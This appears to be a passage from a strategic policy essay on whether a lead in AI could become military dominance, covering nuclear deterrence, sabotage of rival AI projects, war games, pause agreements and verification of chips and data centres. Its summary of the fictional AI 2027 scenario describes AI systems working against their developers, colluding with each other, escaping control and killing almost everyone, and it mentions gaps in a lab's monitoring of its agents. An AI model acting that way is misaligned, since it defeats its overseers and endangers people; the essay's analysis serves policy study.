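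Parrack's third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. ChinaTalk argues that this is unlikely because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind in released models and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It adds about two months to the present lag for unreleased American models, for a true lead of about nine months. It concludes that limits on research would shrink the lead without eliminating it. Delaying releases would probably preserve the lead, since the leader would keep improving while followers waited for new models to copy.

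A pessimistic calculation supports that conclusion. Suppose American companies halve their research computing power, which slows them to 71% of their former speed, while Chinese companies somehow keep advancing at their present pace. A nine-month lead would shrink by about three and a half months a year and last more than two and a half years. But measured lags differ so much between tests that the United States might need a year to notice the change, and the theft of a model could erase the lead immediately. Parrack responds that American companies are not on track to protect themselves from a hostile state, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

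His argument applies to the country, not to any one company. The 9 to 1 advantage over China does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, which also have large stocks of chips. A company that cut its research by half might soon fall behind them, even if the United States stayed ahead of China. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for a rule that also binds their rivals. Amodei called for such a rule in federal law in his November essay.

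## Strategic studies and war games on turning a lead into dominance

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the country leading in AI must use its AI to design weapons or cyber tools, produce them in sufficient numbers and train its armed forces to use them. Its government must then trust the new weapons or tools enough to risk nuclear retaliation if they fail. All of this takes time, during which the rival can respond.

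### What the leader would have to achieve

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, perhaps with drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their infrastructure, but the opponents would still have their nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the deterrent too. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense. For Katzke and Futerman, a decisive military advantage also requires gains in military power too fast for rivals to match.

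In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States has little leverage over anything Russia considers vital, because Russia can threaten to escalate. In such disputes, the side willing to run more risk tends to prevail, even if it is weaker. A leader in AI might still get its way on matters its opponent cares less about.

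### Destroying or disabling a nuclear arsenal

A nuclear power can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. Lalwani lists three ways an attacker could remove it: destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

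Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Searchers depend on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and other noise drowns out. Some submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and send underwater drones to investigate. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker must find every submarine.

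Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them quickly. But the defender could respond cheaply by building decoys, covering roads with netting or making the trucks faster.

The table shows the chance that an attacker destroys every target, assuming that success against one target does not affect the others.

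| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 | Chance of destroying all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Missile defences would let the attacker miss a few targets. But in practice, failures may be correlated, since a decoy that fools the search system once may fool it everywhere.

The attacker can test a missile or a sensor, but it cannot rehearse the whole strike against the real opponent, so it could not check its success rate in advance. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might doubt the claim, or believe it and still refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

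Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, beyond the reach of AI-guided strikes, but an attacker might hack the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of RAND warned the US Senate about the possible "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" from advanced AI. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical uses and fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change the reasons for this shortfall, some more than others. The public record is incomplete, because states have good reason to keep their best cyber tools secret.

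### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI might then be able to afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, lasers that find submarines up to 200 metres deep, and underwater drones that follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of missile interceptors into orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he estimates would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

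Pimpale illustrates AI's effect on costs with an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. At those prices, a country that relies on missile defence will lose a spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the country would win easily. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

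Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale points out that these costs also include a lot of desk work. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

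A rival would also see most of this coming. Winter-Levy notes that filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences would involve physical changes that other states could observe and counter. Software that finds mobile launchers in data a state already collects would be much harder to notice. A defender might not know that its launchers had become vulnerable, though its submarines would probably still be safe.

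### How long armed forces take to adopt new technology

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts for OpenAI. Their paper, *AI and International Security* (2026), reports that many of the experts considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

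Adoption times vary widely. The F-117 took seven years to get from a prototype contract into service, and the F-35 took fourteen, from 2001 to 2015. The United States first test-fired a missile from a Predator drone in February 2001 and used the armed drone in combat that October. The drone and the missile both existed already, so engineers only had to combine them.

AI that analyses satellite images might spread as quickly as the armed Predator, because it improves equipment that armed forces already have. A network of new submarine detectors would probably take years. A disarming strike would need far more preparation than a drone attack. Winter-Levy describes thousands of steps that the attacker must rehearse without making a mistake or provoking the other side into striking first.

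Pruet and colleagues worry that research could outpace military planning. They imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have had its first deployment, but the science would already be 50 years beyond what its designers could have expected by the end of its service. The calculation covers only scientific knowledge, and someone would still have to build the detectors and put them in the sea.

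### What very fast progress would change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could leave a state vulnerable for a time. They think the danger depends on whether the leader turns AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt.

The production times in this example are invented. A leader with better AI starts building a system that could disarm its follower. The follower gets equally good AI seven months later, the average lag for Chinese models since 2023, and only then starts on countermeasures. At ordinary speed, the leader's system takes 60 months to build and the countermeasures take 24.

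| Speed of production | Calendar lag | Leader's system ready | Countermeasures ready | Follower is vulnerable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary for both | 7 months | Month 60 | Month 31 | No time |
| Ten times as fast for both | 7 months | Month 6 | Month 9.4 | 3.4 months |
| Ten times as fast for the leader only | 7 months | Month 6 | Month 31 | 25 months |
| Ten times as fast for both, with a shorter lag | 0.7 months | Month 6 | Month 3.1 | No time |

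Strategic studies conflict most with the theory of runaway leads on this point. Under the dominance doctrine, the leader's chance to dominate grows with the capability gap. In the top row, the follower would have its countermeasures ready more than two years before the leader's system was ready, even if the leader's AI were improving explosively. A runaway lead in AI would become a military lead only if factories, testing and training sped up as well. The danger would be greatest if they sped up only for the leader.

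The example assumes that countermeasures designed with the follower's AI would still work against weapons designed with the leader's AI, which may be far better by then. A leader whose advantage kept growing for decades might eventually defeat any countermeasure. But the follower can build decoys without waiting for better AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They argue that losing the race is much less frightening if AGI doesn't bring a decisive advantage, because the other nations could resist together and might catch up.

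### Why rivals may act during the lull

A follower that expects the leader to disarm it has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman think China or Russia might hack or bomb American data centres and chip factories, or even use small nuclear weapons against them. The attacker would hope that the United States would prefer a limited war to a nuclear exchange. Such an attack might escalate, but it could still be rational if it removed the American lead.

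Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what is at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. They think a project this large would be almost impossible to hide. If rivals expect to win, the race is close and the state cannot count on victory. The argument for racing is therefore partly self-defeating, because the more convincingly Americans say their lead will be decisive, the more reason other countries have to attack.

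Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous long before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more nuclear weapons, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether this uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one.

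The threat of attack could also discourage racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the numbers can also illustrate how a threat of attack might change a state's choice. Suppose an attack would leave a lone racer with 0 points. If the chance of an attack is more than one in four, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 points a state gets when both hold back, so it does better by holding back as long as the other does. It would still race if it expected the other to, which is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma.

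### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an explicit strategy of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might achieve a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed badly, or openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling and power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues see missile attacks on data centres as a last resort and think they are unlikely to be necessary. They want states to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

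The strategy depends on several assumptions:

- A state can learn what its rival's project is doing early enough to stop it.
- It can disable the project, and the rival cannot protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars.
- Both sides know that the other is willing to attack.
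- Governments behave rationally, and the victim of sabotage does not start a wider war.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is easy to recognise, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and to decide for itself when the project has become intolerable. AI companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act.

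History also gives reason to doubt the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as the United States and China do now.

Sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. An AI company can likewise restart a training run from a saved copy. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far ahead will already have trained the AI it needs.

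A credible threat prolongs the lull because no state dares to complete a project that would give it dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, though they don't want the standoff to last for decades. Spying would also prolong the lull if the follower stole methods or models that helped it catch up.

But the threat of sabotage could shorten the lull if the leader thought it could finish before anyone noticed. It would then have a reason to hurry, hide its work and skip safety tests, because its project would be in most danger just before completion. If sabotage led to a nuclear war, neither side might be able to dominate afterward.

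Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a less confrontational approach in which the United States concentrates on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping its options open, whoever is ahead. A follower could similarly make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the value of the leader's advantage without an attack on the leader's data centres.

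### What players do in war games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about an AI race in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides the results. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

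*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people with expert knowledge of AI. Several teams often built the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The runner-up was usually a state allied with a company, such as China with Tencent.

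Some games ended in hurried negotiations, which usually failed to satisfy both states. When players reached an agreement, they often broke it, and cyber or military conflict followed in the last minutes of the game. The best outcomes came after players had built trust over several years of game time and agreed on ways to verify restraint. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

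The games suggest that well-informed people readily turn to sabotage when they fall behind. They are weaker evidence about how real leaders would behave, because players who know a game is about to end lose little by starting a war. They are also weak evidence about whether leads shrink, because teams sometimes finished together after the facilitator had given everyone a breakthrough. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study, and they filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

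RAND's *Day After* exercises are shorter, at two hours each. Participants advise the US president on a crisis caused by advanced AI. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

The *Two Moonshots* scenario is the most relevant to a lull. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to try to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government help.

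Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

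The players disagreed about the same question as the theorists, and their answers affected how much risk they would take. A government that wrongly believed the lull was about to end could therefore end it by acting on that belief. All the players advised the American side, so the exercise cannot show how China would have responded.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. Pruet and colleagues cite it as an account of how rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. In the story, an American company finds signs that its newest AI system is working against it, while a Chinese project is about two months behind. The story has two endings, which depend on whether the company and the government decide to keep using the system.

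In the racing ending of AI 2027, American decision-makers conclude that their two-month lead is too short to slow down for safety work. Their AI then designs a successor that shares its own goals. American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a peace agreement that both governments trust, and then AI kills almost everyone, so neither country turns the lead into lasting dominance.

In the slowdown ending, the company stops using the suspect system and builds others that are easier to monitor. The government transfers American competitors' computing power to the company, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from about 20% to 50%. The company loses its lead during the delay, but the extra computing power lets it pull ahead again. The United States eventually prevails, partly because China's AI has also escaped control and betrays the Chinese government.

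Both endings assume that AI can transform factories and armed forces within a few years. The slowdown ending also assumes, as Parrack does, that the United States can rely on its larger stock of chips if it slows down. That ending also requires China not to attack while the American project is paused, and runners-up in *Intelligence Rising* did not always show such restraint.

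## Detection, verification and shared infrastructure

A follower has more reason to show restraint if the leader also offers to pause. Both countries then give up a chance to win in return for more time to make AI safe, and each has to worry that the other will restart in secret. The agreement can prolong a lull only as long as each country can detect a breakout and respond in time.

### Pausing, racing and cheating

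Gan describes the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can pause its capability research or continue it. Survival is worth 1 point to a country. Strategic control over what follows is worth another 4, which they share equally unless only one has advanced. Continuing research subtracts 0.8 points, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| The country | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
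|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a breakout if one were under way. The chance that they find it within the response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it hoped for.

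Cheating stops being worthwhile once e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no larger than 2.5 − 1.0, so *m* × *w* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan uses this threshold to measure how tempting a breakout is.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* points. Since a joint pause is worth only 1.5 points more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At that rate, the response window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to deter a breakout. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence takes away more points than the pause adds.

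At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so 0.0319 findings a month are enough for the agreement to hold. This standard is very low, because inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, and 68% of breakouts would succeed. The agreement holds only because breaking out, with a 68% chance of 3.2 points and a 32% chance of 1.0, is worth no more on average than the certain 2.5 from complying. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching its rival in time would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Real governments would probably want closer to 90%, because they cannot know how much their rival values winning.

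### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. They use the chips to serve customers and do safety research, but a country that breaks the agreement can switch them to capability research. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root. If the follower broke the agreement after two years, its own research would therefore be four times as fast as at the start, even though the capability gap had not changed.

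| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's two-country model, a race is worth 1.0, and at month 18 the agreement is worth barely more than that. The last date at which the countries would voluntarily cooperate is month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the minimum of 6.89 months. By month 24, both countries would rather race.

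A fixed deadline for detection would fail for the same reason. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a breakout are fast enough at the start, but if the follower cheats in month 12, it catches up after 8.6 months, before the inspectors detect it.

In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would keep it from shrinking. Freezing chip stocks would be a much bigger sacrifice than pausing research, because the same chips also serve customers.

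### What changes the date

Gan varied the example in several ways.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
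| The follower gets 41% of its progress by copying, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the 31.8-month limit comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the 10% risk to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

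Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could reach an agreement, but under Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

The same formula gives a discouraging result for the United States and China. Suppose China is seven months behind, the average lag since 2023, and the leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese one, as Parrack estimates. The Chinese laboratory could catch up in about 8.4 months, even with nothing to copy. At the main value Gan uses for the cost of monitoring, cooperation would be worthwhile for only about four months. If China pooled its chips in one project, the agreement could not start.

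### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. This is a strong assumption, because in his simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months is overtaken but still finishes first. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

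The payoffs are also invented. Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control, and they strongly affect the date. If the leader expected 60% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from pausing, and cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 2.9.

The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. After 6.1 months, joint safety research makes the leader's threat to restart believable, and cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% danger, cooperation is worthwhile for only a few days, because there is less to gain from avoiding a race.

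In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both countries believe their reports. Even when cooperation is worthwhile, each country will still race if it expects the other to. The useful result is therefore how the window shrinks, because the actual number of months could be very different.

### What inspectors can check

The obvious precedent for monitoring a rival's most important weapons is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and submarines, sent inspectors to each other's bases and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. An American government paper written in 1989, during the negotiations, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The response window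 in Gan's model combines the last two.

START was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. Each country could keep thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. But in Gan's analysis, the follower relies mostly on copying, so its own research uses the equivalent of only 1.7% of the leader's research computing power. If both countries used chips equally well, inspectors could miss the whole breakout by overlooking a number of chips equal to 2% of the leader's research chips.

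In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker emphasises quick detection and rules that governments can update as the technology changes. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only if governments prepare for it. In particular, they need affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets.

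| Method | What it could reveal | What people have demonstrated | What they have not publicly demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing power | A baseline for inspectors to check | Exchanges of weapons lists under START | A declaration of AI chips that a rival state has checked |
| Chip counts | Chips missing from a declaration | Export licences that record some sales | Reliable tracking after resale, rental or smuggling |
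| Data-centre audits | What the chips are doing | Outside reviews of AI companies that invited them | Proof for a hostile state that nobody is secretly training a better model |
| Intelligence collection | Undeclared sites and projects | Detection of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 | Discovery of a secret AI project early enough to respond |

Counting chips would be easiest while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. But even the American government has trouble tracking chips after they are sold. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the government is investigating an executive for possible chip smuggling. A treaty would also have to cover the chips each country already owns and those China makes for itself.

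A complete count of chips would not show whether anyone was cheating, because the same chips can be used to train a more capable model, answer customers' questions or do safety research. Inspectors would have to study the software or records of what the chips were used for. METR and Redwood Research found gaps even in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and a government hiding a breakout would not invite reviewers in.

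American companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September have to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The auditors will check how these companies control their models. They could develop methods that treaty inspectors need, but an auditor paid by an American company is unlikely to convince China.

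Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared data centres, which need large buildings, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. They would find it harder to spot a secret project inside a declared data centre, where none of this would look unusual. Spies or hackers might discover one, but nobody can say in advance how long that would take, and the parties to an agreement would need a rough estimate.

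### When detection makes things worse

Better information can slow a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But in their model, rivals cut corners when they learn they are closely matched, so accurate monitoring could shorten a lull between such countries.

Detection could also end a lull violently. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a state decides whether to attack a rival that is building a new weapon. The state's estimate of how soon the rival will finish predicts war better than the existence of the programme does. News of an AI breakout might lead to protests and a restart if the rival is ten months from finishing, but an attack may look like the only response if only two weeks remain.

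Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that inspections can endanger the country that admits them, because the information about its weapons that shows a rival it is complying may also help the rival defeat it. For AI, an inspector who reads training software to find out what it does can also learn how to copy it, and a complete list of data centres would help anyone planning sabotage.

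Gan's cost of monitoring covers money and effort but not the danger that inspections expose secrets. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.5 points to each country, the gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 1.0 points, and the most monitoring each country would pay for would fall to 0.037 findings a month. The response window would then have to be at least 10.3 months, so the agreement would last just under six months instead of almost nineteen.

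One possible answer is to design inspections that reveal very little. The essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes "structured transparency", which lets a country verify compliance while protecting sensitive information. For example, inspectors might learn that a training run had exceeded an agreed size without seeing the model or the data. Both countries would have to trust the equipment that reported this. The essay suggests that they could start with imperfect systems and use them to check better ones. That is plausible, but if one country suspected the other of tampering with the early systems, they might never get to the better ones.

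### Slowing the follower

A leader can also lengthen the response window by slowing the follower down. Gan compared three ways of doing this, assuming in each case that the leader moves its researchers to safety work and pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

| Policy | Follower's catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
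| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Chip export controls are meant to achieve something like the changes in the second and third rows, and better security against theft and distillation would achieve something like the change in the last. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, the largest gain in the table. This doesn't prove that security is the better policy, because halving diffusion is also the largest intervention and nobody knows which of the three would be easiest.

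Gan derives a simpler rule for small changes. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds a tenth of the calendar lag to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months and a lag of six, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is only four months, which implies that the follower copies more, the cut in diffusion adds 0.8 months and the cut in research adds 0.4. If the lag is eight months, the cut in diffusion adds 0.4 months and the cut in research adds 0.8. The United States would therefore need to know how much China copies before deciding which policy deserves more effort.

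Slowing the follower could help or hurt an agreement. The longer window gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. But a follower that expects to lose a race to a much stronger leader may also expect a smaller share of control afterwards, which shortens the agreement in Gan's game. His model does not connect the two effects, so it cannot show which is larger. This complicates Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before seeking global coordination, because China might by then have less reason to cooperate.

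### Sharing chips, data centres and research

Countries can share parts of AI development and still compete. The main forms of shared infrastructure have different effects on a lull.

| Form | Effect on the capability gap | Warning of a breakout | Point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common chip suppliers | Narrows if the follower can buy, widens if it cannot | Large or unusual orders | Governments can refuse export licences |
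| Audited joint clusters | Small, unless the countries also share models | Large training runs elsewhere, or the expulsion of auditors | Auditors or the host government can stop a training run |
| Open research | Narrows | A rival that suddenly stops publishing | None |
| Joint project | Disappears between members, may widen for outsiders | Members can see one another's work inside the project | The project's voting rules |

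Chip supply is the only one of these that already gives a government much control over a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that Chinese companies could buy under licence. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that these companies were ordering few H200s because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Each restriction gives China another reason to develop its own chips, which the United States can't count or withhold.

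China has some control over the supply chain too. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. As long as each country needs the other's materials or machines, neither can cut the other off without hurting itself, which may discourage both from racing.

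An audited cluster is a large group of connected chips whose use outsiders can check. If a treaty allowed large training runs only in such clusters, finding one anywhere else would prove a violation, whatever its purpose. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy relied on the same idea. The host government could still expel the auditors and take the chips. Dividing the clusters between the two countries would limit how much either could seize.

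If the countries trained models together in these clusters, they would have equal capability, and neither could use a lead to dominate the other. But neither would have the time that a lead provides, so a country that broke out of the agreement would be ahead at once. In Gan's model, the agreement therefore works only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is decisive. It is worthwhile until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead, and until month 22.8 if it needs an 18-month lead.

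Open research creates no point of control, since nobody can withdraw a published method. It helps the follower catch up and can make an agreement harder to keep. Under Gan's equations, doubling the follower's copying speed cuts the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to about nine, and moves the last month in which cooperation is worthwhile from about month 19 to month 11. A halt in publication can also serve as a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

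Countries could share safety research while keeping capability research secret. In one of Gan's scenarios, both countries' projects run to completion, and the leader spends 25% of its computing power on safety. The chance of catastrophe is 90% if the follower continues its own weaker safety programme and 35% if it also adopts half of what the leader learns. But the two kinds of research are not always separable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to a company or an army.

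Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Each member's voting power depended on its investment, and Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with about 61% of the votes. The United States gave up some revenue and control in return for its partners' money and markets, and the American share declined as more countries joined.

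An AI project similar to Intelsat could reassure American allies that the United States would not dominate them, and it would let them see what the leading developer was doing. It would do less to reassure China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. An AI project that excluded China might even shorten the lull by combining the leading countries' resources. If China joined, the members would have to share their most advanced models with a rival or agree on who could use them.

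### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that combines many of these measures. It is called Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

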